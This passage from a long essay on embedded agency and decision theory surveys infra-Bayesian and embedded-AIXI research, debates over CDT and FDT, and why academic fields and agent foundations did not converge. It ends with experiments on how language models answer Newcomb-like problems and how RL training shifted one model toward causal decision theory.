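before rescaling. The added term is the expected reward from the histories that L has ruled out. If a fair coin would have brought $6 on heads and it lands tails, the agent adds 3 to the constant. With several hypotheses, these constants affect which one is worst, and so keep later choices in line with the original plan.

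Counterfactual mugging remains difficult because an agent can't learn from observation what a predictor would have done in a world that didn't happen. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make commitments that the predictor can see, so that the agent can learn their effects. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments early and be stuck with them, and Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time.

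Aryal and colleagues built a first working infra-Bayesian agent for very simple problems. In the small Newcomb problem, it follows the best policy, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent. But they gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. In another experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines, and in risky worlds the machine with the higher payoff occasionally loses it 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered such a loss in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent of worlds to be risky. A Bayesian agent with correct expectations did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent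 with correct expectations.

Kosoy has told Dai that she wouldn't call his problems wide open, partly because of unpublished work on how infra-Bayesian agents bargain. In the same exchange, she withdrew a claim that these agents always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents as physical parts of the world, also seems to imply that no experience is worse than having none, which she finds hard to accept for people.

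### Putting AIXI inside its world

Other researchers have started from AIXI. The most direct change is to let it predict its own actions along with its observations, using one universal mixture of programs for both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and prove that it can fail even in an environment that simply returns the agent's latest action as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives shrinks towards zero.

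The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another symbol. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself.

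Reflective oracles avoid this failure by letting the agent include its own behaviour among its hypotheses. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses them to describe an agent that treats its actions as evidence and plans one step at a time. Suppose radiation in one room of a damaged nuclear plant flips bits in a cleaning robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to the room, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn from experience that its actions go wrong there.

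An agent with this ability may not trust its own later choices. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach a nearby island and swims very well. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink. An agent that plans every step in advance will jump in and swim. One that predicts its later actions may not be sure it will swim, so it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own later choices would act almost optimally, but the proof has a gap and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

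The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also predict themselves, and do so well enough to approach an equilibrium with one another, but they too rely on an oracle. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limits on computing power, since an agent without such limits has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. He thinks a complete theory would have to provide something like the best program for a given physical machine. Russell and Subramanian defined such a program in 1995 but did not say how an agent could find it.

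## Were these fields trying to build a general theory of agency?

Russell and Subramanian knew that their theory was incomplete, but few of the economists, philosophers and logicians whose results bear on embedded agency described those results as parts of a larger theory. If they were working towards one anyway, many able people have failed to find it over seventy years, but if they weren't, hardly anybody may have tried. Their stated aims are some evidence of which is true. It also helps to ask whether any of them took on the whole problem, and how much of their work agent foundations researchers have used.

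### Prediction, explanation and ideal deciders

Decision theorists had broad ambitions in the 1950s. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) recall that the field seemed to offer a "general-purpose theory" that could both describe how people choose and recommend how they should. It was general because one formula covered every kind of choice, from buying insurance to placing a bet. The formula represented the agent only as a set of probabilities and utilities.

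Economists who study how people actually choose can have a narrower goal. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that such work should predict what people do and help us understand it. Suppose a model explains why people insure their houses by assuming that they care only about money and always avoid risk. A customer who plays poker with friends contradicts the model. Dekel and Lipman would still use it to predict who buys car insurance, because it was never meant to explain poker. They think we understand things by deciding what to ignore, and that a model as complicated as the world would be no more useful than a map on a scale of one inch to the inch.

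By that standard, an economic model that leaves out an agent's ability to rewrite itself is not unfinished, unless the omission spoils the predictions that matter. The economist Lipman certainly knew what such models leave out, since he analyzed the infinite regress of deciding how to decide.

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what an agent's probabilities and utilities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers typically regard them as real states of mind, while economists typically regard them as a way of representing the agent's preferences. On the economists' reading, two machines that would always make the same choices have the same beliefs, however different their programs are. That leaves little to say about how an agent could inspect its own beliefs, or how a memory fault could corrupt them. Okasha prefers the philosophers'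 reading for describing behaviour, but argues that normative work needs the economists' reading.

Cognitive scientists do study how decisions are made inside the head, but usually only in humans. Lieder and Griffiths, for example, use resource-rational analysis to try to explain why people use the mental shortcuts they do. Psychologists of judgement often use an ideal agent as a benchmark, and some then look for ways to help people choose better. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a 2025 post on a statistics blog, defends this benchmark. An ideal Bayesian's score is the most that anyone could expect to achieve with the same information, so researchers can use it to work out what a chart or an explanation is worth to the people who see it, without knowing how to build the ideal agent.

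Philosophers more often ask what rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the main question of normative decision theory as what criteria an agent's preferences should satisfy. Brian Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider does decide, rather than how we should decide, as is commonly thought. He thinks the theory is useful because the idealisation helps to explain what real people do. He thinks we shouldn't copy these deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us. For instance, an ideal decider never checks its arithmetic, but a person who never checked theirs would make more mistakes. If Weatherson is right, decision theorists can leave out limited memory for the same reason that physicists leave out friction, but people studying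 embedded agents can't, because such limits are what they study.

According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Bermúdez distinguishes three jobs for decision theory: guiding an agent's choices, assessing whether they are rational, and explaining them. He argues that a theory can't do one of these jobs without doing the others, and concludes that no extension of the standard theory can do any of them. The reviewer found the conclusion less convincing than the discussion.

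### Who wanted more?

A few researchers did want a theory of something closer to a whole agent. Simon studied how people choose, and by 1956 he and Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, but he left self-improvement aside. In 1965, Good wrote about machines that design better machines, but he didn't work out how such a machine could judge its successor. Russell and Subramanian came closer with bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's whole program.

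Hutter wanted a complete definition of intelligence, but his definition was for an agent outside its world. Orseau and Ring's 2012 attempt to put the agent entirely inside its world seems to have been among the first, and it started from Hutter's AIXI, not from economics or philosophy.

### A criterion or a procedure?

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in the thread *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. A reader was troubled that academic experts seemed so sceptical of MIRI's decision theories. Shlegeris passed on Paul Christiano's view that the two sides were mostly answering different questions. He also wondered whether the sceptics would really agree that nobody should build an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT).

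Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that he was sympathetic to CDT but wouldn't build such an AI. He explained that philosophers who defend CDT are defending a criterion of rightness, which says that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. AI researchers usually use "CDT" to mean a decision procedure, which is to always pick the act that meets this criterion.

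One can consistently accept the criterion and reject the procedure. An engineer who accepts the causal criterion should build a one-boxing robot if the predictor has yet to examine it. Utilitarians often say, similarly, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but that people who try to calculate happiness all day may produce less of it. Garfinkel thought the rival criteria would mostly support the same AI designs, so AI researchers had little reason to find out which was correct. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invited confusion by presenting FDT as a normative principle. Schwarz made a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he said they had conflated two questions.

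Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, denied that there were two questions. He argued that what makes a decision good doesn't depend on whether a brain or a machine makes it, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. Garfinkel agreed, but said his distinction was between a claim about rationality and a process for choosing, not between people and machines. Bensinger answered that MIRI cared mainly about criteria too. FDT is called "functional" and not "algorithmic" because it concerns which choices an agent's decision process outputs, whatever its steps. Academic philosophers also write procedures when they need them, as Joyce and Arntzenius did for the man in Damascus.

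The remaining disagreement was about whether a criterion can be correct if it advises agents not to follow it. Bensinger thought such advice counted heavily against CDT, especially given what a CDT agent would turn itself into. Suppose a CDT robot can rewrite its program on Monday and will later play the Prisoner's Dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

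- If someone will make the copy on Tuesday, the copy will inherit whatever the robot writes on Monday. Rewriting itself to cooperate causes both to cooperate, so the robot does so and gets 3.
- If someone made the copy on Sunday, Monday's rewriting can't affect it. Cooperating would cost the robot 1 whatever the copy did, so the robot keeps a program that defects. The copy reasons in the same way, and each gets 1.

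Bensinger saw no principled reason for the date to matter, and considered the resulting program, nicknamed "son-of-CDT", both ugly and unsuccessful.

Garfinkel replied that this shows at most that agents should not follow CDT as a procedure, which its defenders already accept. To conclude that the causal criterion is false, one must also assume that a criterion is not true if agents should not adopt the procedure that matches it. He called this assumption "No Self-Effacement". He was more convinced by "Don't Make Things Worse", the principle that it is never rational to do what will definitely leave you worse off.

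The two principles conflict in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million and leaves the other $1,000 makes itself $1,000 worse off. But the predictor gives the million only to agents that would do this. So if a criterion rules out leaving the $1,000, then by that same criterion an agent should make itself, beforehand, into the kind that will violate it. Garfinkel thought that choosing between the principles came down to intuition.

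Bensinger's main argument was that agents that follow CDT get less of what they want, even if they can rewrite themselves. Garfinkel asked how he was measuring this. Son-of-CDT is by definition the program whose adoption causes the highest expected value. It does worse only if one also counts what the choice indicates about copies made earlier, and a defender of CDT denies that this should count. Bensinger suggested comparing actual average results, and Garfinkel answered that winning a bad bet doesn't make it a good choice. Luck matters less in a long-run average than in a single bet, but one still has to decide which cases to average over. In a later post, Jesse Clifton and a co-author also argue that rationality can't be reduced to "winning", and that it needs some principles that aren't justified by their results.

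Bensinger suspected that CDT's appeal comes from imagining ourselves as free agents acting on the world from outside it. He argued that if a person's choice is one physical process among others, it isn't strange for that process to follow a rule that does badly in 1 per cent of cases and very well in the rest. Garfinkel doubted that this favoured either side, because if the past settles everything, it rules out the alternatives that any criterion tells us to compare.

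Another participant asked why there should be a correct criterion at all. Perhaps decision theory is like voting, where Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked system can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. Garfinkel thought this quite possible, and said AI researchers would then have even less reason to read the academic literature, because academics would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

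Garfinkel seems right about what most academic decision theorists were looking for. But an engineer who wants the best procedure needs a standard for "best", and the choice of standard can change which program is best. For example, programming the robot to cooperate with the Sunday copy is a mistake by the causal standard but the right design by FDT's. Garfinkel said during the exchange that he had become less sure the theories would agree about AI design. Philosophers' work on criteria therefore bears on the engineer's question, though it doesn't explain how a small machine could find the program that is best by the right criterion.

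The same distinction has come up inside agent foundations. In August 2021, MIRI researchers discussed decision theory with staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Bensinger published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Garrabrant partly held that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that an agent that pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe. Demski expected better concepts to remove this paradox, because true standards of rationality "should be capable of giving sound advice to embedded agents." He would therefore consider a criterion unfinished if real agents can't use it safely. Thorstad judges acts and methods separately, so he would not consider such a criterion incomplete for that reason.

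### What MIRI wanted from decision theory

Decision theorists can ask a normative, a constructive or a descriptive question. In Newcomb's problem, the normative question is which choice is rational. The constructive question is what program an engineer should install in a robot that will face the problem, and the descriptive question is what people or machines actually choose. A reader might naturally assume that MIRI was asking the constructive question.

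Bensinger has said that MIRI was not trying to make sure that future AI systems use decision theory. Puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination interested MIRI because they revealed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. People evolved without anyone understanding probability, and trial and error might produce an AI in the same way. But engineers who don't understand reasoning can't tell in advance which designs will be safe. He compared understanding reasoning to knowing the law of gravity, which doesn't provide a design for a rocket but makes designing one far easier.

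Soares gave a more mathematical reason. Let Q be the set of actions an AI could take next, and let

$$f:Q\to\mathbb R$$

give the value of the universe if it takes each one. The AI has to find an action for which f is high. It can't calculate f exactly, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty. It also needs the right f, and different decision theories disagree about what "if the AI takes this action" means. Soares's formula makes logical uncertainty and decision theory two parts of one problem, which is what someone would do who was trying to build a general theory.

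Not everyone in agent foundations has been so ambitious. Dai has written that he isn't optimistic about solving decision theory definitively. He studies it partly to understand rationality, free will and the ways an AI's decisions could go wrong. Others work on the descriptive question. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) describes their most ambitious aim as taking a neural network's weights, or a model of a squirrel's cells, and working out what goals the system has, if any. The post places "Embedded Agency" in the normative branch and reports that the hope of building a safe AI directly from a normative theory had faded as AI advanced. One reader suspected that normative work was largely misguided, because theories developed without data rarely describe real systems.

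The descriptive researchers have moved closer to economics, since they too want to explain the behaviour of agents they find in the world. But they want to identify a system's goals by examining its parts, whereas many economists are content to infer them from its choices.

### What "Embedded Agency" cites

Demski and Garrabrant published a list of the works that "Embedded Agency" draws on, with 51 entries. Sorted by field and type of publication, they are:

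| Field and type of work | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations and AI alignment: posts and articles on LessWrong, MIRI's blog and similar sites | 23 |
| Agent foundations: MIRI technical reports and one draft | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence and the mathematics of agents: papers and a thesis | 20 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Management science | 1 |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper is among the twenty, although its subject is philosophical. Eight of the twenty, including the FDT paper, share an author with "Embedded Agency" or with one of the MIRI technical reports on the list.

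The philosophy entry is Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*. The economics entry is a paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, known for the law that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. The third outside entry, by James Smith and Robert Winkler, explains why the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. None of the three belongs to the literatures on bounded rationality, logical omniscience, self-locating belief or Newcomb's problem. All six works listed under decision theory come from MIRI or LessWrong. Stuart Russell appears only as a co-author of a paper on how machines can learn what people want, and Simon, Good and Joyce don't appear.

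The count does understate what the field owes to earlier work. The list includes *Logical Induction*, which draws on Hacking, Savage and Gaifman. It also includes the paper that solved Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem and two entries on Löb's theorem. "Embedded Agency" therefore draws on much of this older work indirectly, through a few technical papers. Even so, this work is a small share of what economists and philosophers had produced.

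### How many people have worked on it?

The academic literature on choice is very large, but much of it has little to do with embedded agents. In 2009, Dekel and Lipman wrote of "an enormous amount of research" and listed topics including temptation, regret and ambiguity. Ambiguity, for example, concerns people who would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* classifies such questions as being about how to score a gamble once its possible outcomes are known. LessWrong's debates are instead almost entirely about what to suppose when considering an action.

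In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 48 decision theorists answered the question about Newcomb's problem. As a count of specialists, this leaves out those who didn't take the survey, as well as economists and computer scientists. Most of the 48 presumably spend much of their time on other things.

The evidence for the size of agent foundations is only indirect. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said that the field was small enough for whatever Demski said about updateless theories to be the "standard view". The list for "Embedded Agency" also suggests a small group, since 35 of its 51 entries have at least one author among just eight people (Bensinger, Christiano, Demski, Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and Yudkowsky). This fits a field with perhaps ten to thirty full-time researchers around 2020, but that range is a guess from authorship and could easily be wrong by a factor of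 two.

Whether academics put in more effort than this depends on how much of their work counts as relevant. If 500 of them each spent 2 per cent of their time on questions that a theory of embedded agency would also have to answer, that would equal ten full-time researchers. At 20 per cent, it would equal a hundred.

### Neglected, or tried and failed?

People who want their research to do as much good as possible often look for neglected problems, because the easier discoveries there may not have been made yet. Specialists have already worked on Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and satisficing for decades, and a newcomer who ignores their work will probably repeat it, as LessWrong's writers partly did with Meacham's.

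The argument that these fields neglected something is much stronger for questions that arise only when someone tries to combine the theories. One is when an agent that is still learning logic should choose its policy, which few people outside agent foundations had a reason to ask. Another is how a small agent could find the best program for its own machine, and even Russell and Subramanian did not get that far.

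The opposite claim, that decades of failure show the problem to be hopeless, is weaker if people were not trying to solve it. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that a general theory is within reach of present methods. If seventy years of work aimed at such a theory would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding it, its absence should lower our probability to about 17 per cent. If the work was aimed elsewhere and had only a 10 per cent chance of producing the theory by accident, our probability should fall only to about 47 per cent.

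But some researchers did work on the problem directly. Savage, Hacking and Lipman asked how a theory of rational belief or choice could do without logical omniscience. Nearly fifty years passed between Savage's question about π and logical induction, which is only a partial answer. MIRI's researchers have worked on logical counterfactuals and still have no satisfactory account of them. They were few and had much less time than the academic fields, but their lack of success is better evidence that the problem is hard than any number of papers on other topics, such as insurance.

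## Why did the separate lines of work not converge?

If most economists and philosophers had other aims, that would explain why they didn't build a general theory of agency, but not why useful results often took decades to reach other fields. It also wouldn't explain why the few people who did want a general theory couldn't assemble one from the existing work.

### Slow discovery

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared research to a financial market. Traders in an efficient market find bargains almost at once, but Muehlhauser thought that theoretical discovery was fairly inefficient, with long gaps between when somebody could have had an idea and when somebody did. He wrote that causal decision theorists began to use causal graphs only in 2003. Nobody described a consistent way for an agent to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities until 2013, although that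 result builds on ideas from the 1940s. Philosophers took until 2010 to analyse Good's 1959 argument about machines that design better machines.

Muehlhauser's explanation was partly about incentives, since theorists often gain little personally from making progress. He admitted that decision theory was a "glaring exception", because a philosopher can make a name in it and able people had already spent a great many hours on it. Yet a workshop that MIRI held in September 2013 produced plenty of easy results. He had no explanation for this and asked his readers for one.

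One of his dates also looks too late. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used causal graphs to analyse Newcomb-like problems in 1994, soon after Glymour and others had worked out the theory of such graphs.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, replied that research is about as efficient as much of industry. Other people had already explored almost every promising idea he came up with, including some he thought quite clever. He usually made progress when a problem needed several tools that were each fairly rare in his field. One of his papers, for example, combined a method from optimisation with one from statistics. On this view, such a problem stays unsolved until someone happens to know all the tools it needs.

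A shortage of people who knew more than one of the relevant fields fits the history of embedded agency better than weak rewards do. To prove that two FairBots cooperate, somebody had to connect program equilibrium with Löb's theorem. Developing logical induction took people who knew both Gaifman's work in logic and the theory of learning from expert advice.

Other readers pointed out that physics has similar delays. Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics requires only first-year college mathematics, but it appeared about thirty years after Einstein and two colleagues published the puzzle it addresses. Solved problems also look easier than they were, because anyone can see afterwards which old ideas fitted together, but not how many other combinations people would have had to try.

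A delay matters only if the result was worth having sooner. Christiano, who had worked on the 2013 result about probabilities, agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser was overstating its significance. He still thought the topic was important, since no formal framework could yet express the idea that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality.

### Journals, training and style

One obstacle was getting finished results to the people who could use them. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's main difficulty was presenting its results in a way that appealed to philosophers, which he called a highly specialised skill. MIRI tried to pay Briggs $20,000 to do it. Although two of Briggs's papers on decision theory had appeared in the *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of outstanding articles, the job proved too much work.

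Philosophers also have trouble with their journals. Another participant quoted a complaint attached to a 2011 paper first drafted in 2003. One journal had kept the paper for nearly two years before deciding it was too long.

Agent foundations researchers also created barriers. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth complains that the community around LessWrong values cleverness over scholarship and underestimates the slow, cumulative progress of academia. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", agreed that the community tends to be dismissive. But he thought working things out for oneself is often worth the extra time, and that academics avoid topics they consider too speculative.

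If separation were the main obstacle to convergence, we would expect fields to rediscover each other's ideas and to adopt each other's results quickly once somebody translated them. Both have happened. Dai arrived at updatelessness after Meacham had submitted his article, and AIXI theorists took up the grain of truth problem from economics with a few changes of vocabulary.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) says that decision theory has no such common vocabulary and proposes one taken from the statistical study of cause and effect. Its framework measures how well a decision theory would perform if education or policy made a whole population follow it. This gives a definite answer to Garfinkel's question of how to measure whether a theory's followers get what they want, though a defender of another theory could still object to the choice of measure.

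However, separation cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers at one small institute, or working closely with it, developed logical induction, functional decision theory and reflective oracles. They read each other's drafts and shared a vocabulary, but their theories still don't fit together.

### Did the tools come too late?

A general theory may have required mathematics that nobody had yet invented. Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. In Altair's view, people in Charles Babbage's time had seen enough to do it, even without knowing anything about transistors.

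Some work on embedded agency did have to wait for earlier mathematics. Nobody could have defined AIXI before Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936. But the question of whether a machine can trust a successor that uses the same proof system requires little beyond Löb's theorem, which was published in 1955. Somebody could have asked it more than fifty years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did. Logicians of the 1950s had the tools but no plan to build a machine that would rewrite itself, so differing aims explain this delay better than missing mathematics.

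Muehlhauser came to a similar conclusion about decision theory. He thought causal graphs and program equilibrium had made promising new approaches possible, but that researchers had not needed them for most of the easy results found so far.

Logical counterfactuals are different, because MIRI's researchers had a reason to study them and could draw on all of modern logic. The problem either is very hard or has no clean solution.

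### Is there one theory to find?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the name "realism about rationality" to the belief, which he doubted, that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists. Physicists have an exact definition of momentum that applies to everything that moves, whereas biologists find evolutionary fitness useful without having an equally exact definition that covers every case. If rationality is more like fitness, several theories might each describe part of it well without ever combining into one.

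Ngo has since written, in the discussion of Altair's essay, that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Wyeth now holds a view closer to Ngo's old one. People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", and he is about 65 per cent confident that this is wrong. He compares agency to biological life. Living things share some general principles, such as evolution by natural selection, but work through many different mechanisms, and nobody expects one equation to cover them. When a reader asked him to classify a list of possible agents, he accepted a nematode worm and the company Amazon, called a thermostat a very weak agent at most, and rejected evolution. He sees agents as a cluster of similar things with no sharp boundary.

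Wyeth thinks maximising expected utility works well as a theory of ideal agents, and he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of limited ones. Ngo answered that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory, just as problems with the physics of space and time were clues before Einstein. Another participant argued that a full theory of agents with limited resources should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limit rises. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this only describes what such a theory would look like if it existed.

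Wyeth also pointed out that several fields already share powerful ideas about agency, such as probability theory. Benson-Tilsen objected that one could have said the same of biology before Darwin. Wyeth answered that the formal understanding of agency is probably more complete than biology was in 1800, though he wasn't sure of the history. Benson-Tilsen replied that after Linnaeus had classified the known species, a biologist could have said that the subject now had a good conceptual scheme and was no longer confused. Darwin's theory later made that scheme look poor.

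Both sides can cite the conflicts between the partial theories as evidence. Ngo would see them as the anomalies that come before a new theory, while Wyeth would see them as the result of applying several useful models outside the areas they suit. The two views do lead to different expectations about future work. If Wyeth is right, researchers will keep finding connections between the theories, with no natural end point. He also doubts that AI safety requires one, since engineers usually need to solve particular problems, such as how a system can reliably accept correction.

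### A mistake on both sides

Kosoy's objection that decision theorists should not separate choosing from learning applies to academic philosophers as well as to MIRI's researchers. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, she gave the example of an agent that plays Newcomb's problem many times. Taking one box yields a million dollars and taking both yields a thousand, so an agent that learns from rewards will learn to take one box. The agent looks like a follower of CDT, but it succeeds because its learned model treats taking one box as the cause of the money appearing, even though it is not the physical cause.

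This works if the predictor foresees each choice or learns from the agent's earlier ones. It can fail in the small version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. Kosoy expected the agent to take both boxes if the predictor studies its source code and ignores its choices.

Demski raised a harder case, in which the predictor bases each forecast on the agent's previous choice and the meetings are very far apart. The agent cares so little about the distant future that a million dollars at the next meeting is worth less to it than $1,000 today. It will take both boxes every time, although it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy replied that this agent values the present more and should act accordingly. Demski still thought something was going wrong, because if the agent and the predictor had time to think before the first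 meeting, a one-boxing agent would be richer from the start.

If Kosoy is right, theories that treat learning and choice together should be the easiest to join, and some evidence supports this. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about each other while they choose, and their work is the clearest case of agent foundations gaining from economics. By contrast, in the philosophical literature on Newcomb's problem, the agent usually starts with the right beliefs about the predictor, and the two sides have argued for fifty years without settling it. Kosoy's programme hasn't united the theories yet either, but it is much younger.

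### Working without experiments

In most sciences, experiments eliminate some of the rival theories. Altair says he can't think of an experiment that would help with his current work, which is reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He wants to understand something real, but he thinks he and his colleagues already have the information they need and have not yet understood it. He also can't experiment on very powerful agents, because none exist and making one would be too dangerous. He doesn't think current AI models show the behaviour he is trying to explain.

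He compares his field to the theory of computation. Turing's 1936 paper did not depend on experiments, and researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anybody built a quantum computer.

In the longest reply to Altair's essay, a critic objected that we remember such cases because they worked. Mathematicians produce a vast number of elegant structures, and most will never describe anything outside mathematics. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise. The critic pointed out that people and current AI models are both agents of a sort, and researchers can study them today. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first very powerful AI. Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists also cannot test directly.

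Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little more than three years of work, he didn't yet have one whose claims were substantial enough to be worth testing. That is a fair answer about his intentions, but it gives neither him nor anyone funding him a way to distinguish a theory that needs more time from one that started with the wrong definitions.

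One participant had already predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at predicting sequences from the mixture of programs that AIXI uses. This was tested, and apparently they are. He described the link between this result and the theory as very loose.

The lack of experiments probably matters less for theorems than for definitions. Mathematicians seldom run experiments, yet they agree about what they have proved, and nobody in these debates disputes the theorems of Löb or Nachbar. People disagree about what a theory of good choices should measure. They have mostly tried to settle this with intuitions about cases such as the bomb in the left-hand box, but their intuitions differ.

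### Do language models fit the theory?

The artificial agents that researchers can now study are not the kind many of them expected. According to one critic on LessWrong, early agent foundations research seems to have assumed that an advanced AI's decision procedure would be separate from its model of the world and simple enough for people to understand, and that the AI would get closer to an ideal decision theory as it became more capable. In a language model, knowledge and decision-making are mixed together in one neural network, and a larger network is usually harder to understand.

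These points are reasons not to treat UDT or FDT as a design for such a system, since both need an explicit model of the world. They are weaker objections to using embedded agency to describe the system's situation. A company can inspect a language model's internal workings, retrain it and run thousands of copies on the same input, so having the model play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself is an ordinary experiment.

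Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built DTBench to test how well models understand such situations. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and random guessing gets 40 per cent of them right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent correctly. Models can therefore follow most of the reasoning in this field when a question has a definite answer.

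A further 130 questions ask which choices the models themselves favour. Models that do better on the first set tend to favour CDT less on the second, with a correlation of about 0.8 across all the models tested and 0.97 among Anthropic's. Most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from FDT or UDT, but when asked directly, models typically say they prefer FDT or UDT.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gave seven leading models the classic puzzles. All seven chose one box in Newcomb's problem and gave one third as Sleeping Beauty's probability for heads. Six answered a question about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, and all six chose to smoke. Together, the answers to the two decision problems fit FDT better than CDT or EDT.

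The author then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is now worth

$$0.99\times 1{,}001\approx 991,$$

and taking both is worth

$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 2{,}001\approx 1{,}010,$$

so even EDT recommends both boxes. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models switched to taking both. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek's model and still took one box.

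The models learned from text that includes LessWrong, so they should not be treated as independent experts who have converged on the truth. After an earlier test, *every major llm endorses newcomb one boxing*, a reader noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong that few philosophers would use. The wording of the question can also affect a model's answer. In another test, Fable took both boxes by default, but took one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

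Training can also change a model's opinion. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers collected 16 of the model's answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average.

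Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it scores

$$\frac{7\times 1+8\times(-1)}{15}\approx -0.07.$$

Each defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it scores

$$\frac{8\times 2+7\times 0}{15}\approx 1.07.$$

The training compares one answer with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is how causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act. It therefore rewards defection, although each member would score 1 if everybody cooperated.

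The trained model was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory, including in abstract discussion. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Before training, the model never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same situation, it never said yes, before or after training. The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in a company's ordinary training.

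For comparison, they also asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct. Each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

How models behave in games is a separate matter from what they say about theories. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. A model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a copy of itself, so shared identity had no effect beyond that of the correlation. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), signals that the other player is similar can lead a model to cooperate. The paper measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions.

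Experiments of this kind can't show which decision theory is right, but they can test descriptive claims that philosophers have only been able to argue about. For example, critics of FDT ask how closely an agent's choice is connected to the choice of a similar but not identical agent. With language models, researchers can vary how similar the agents are and measure how often their choices match.

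### Can AI join the pieces?

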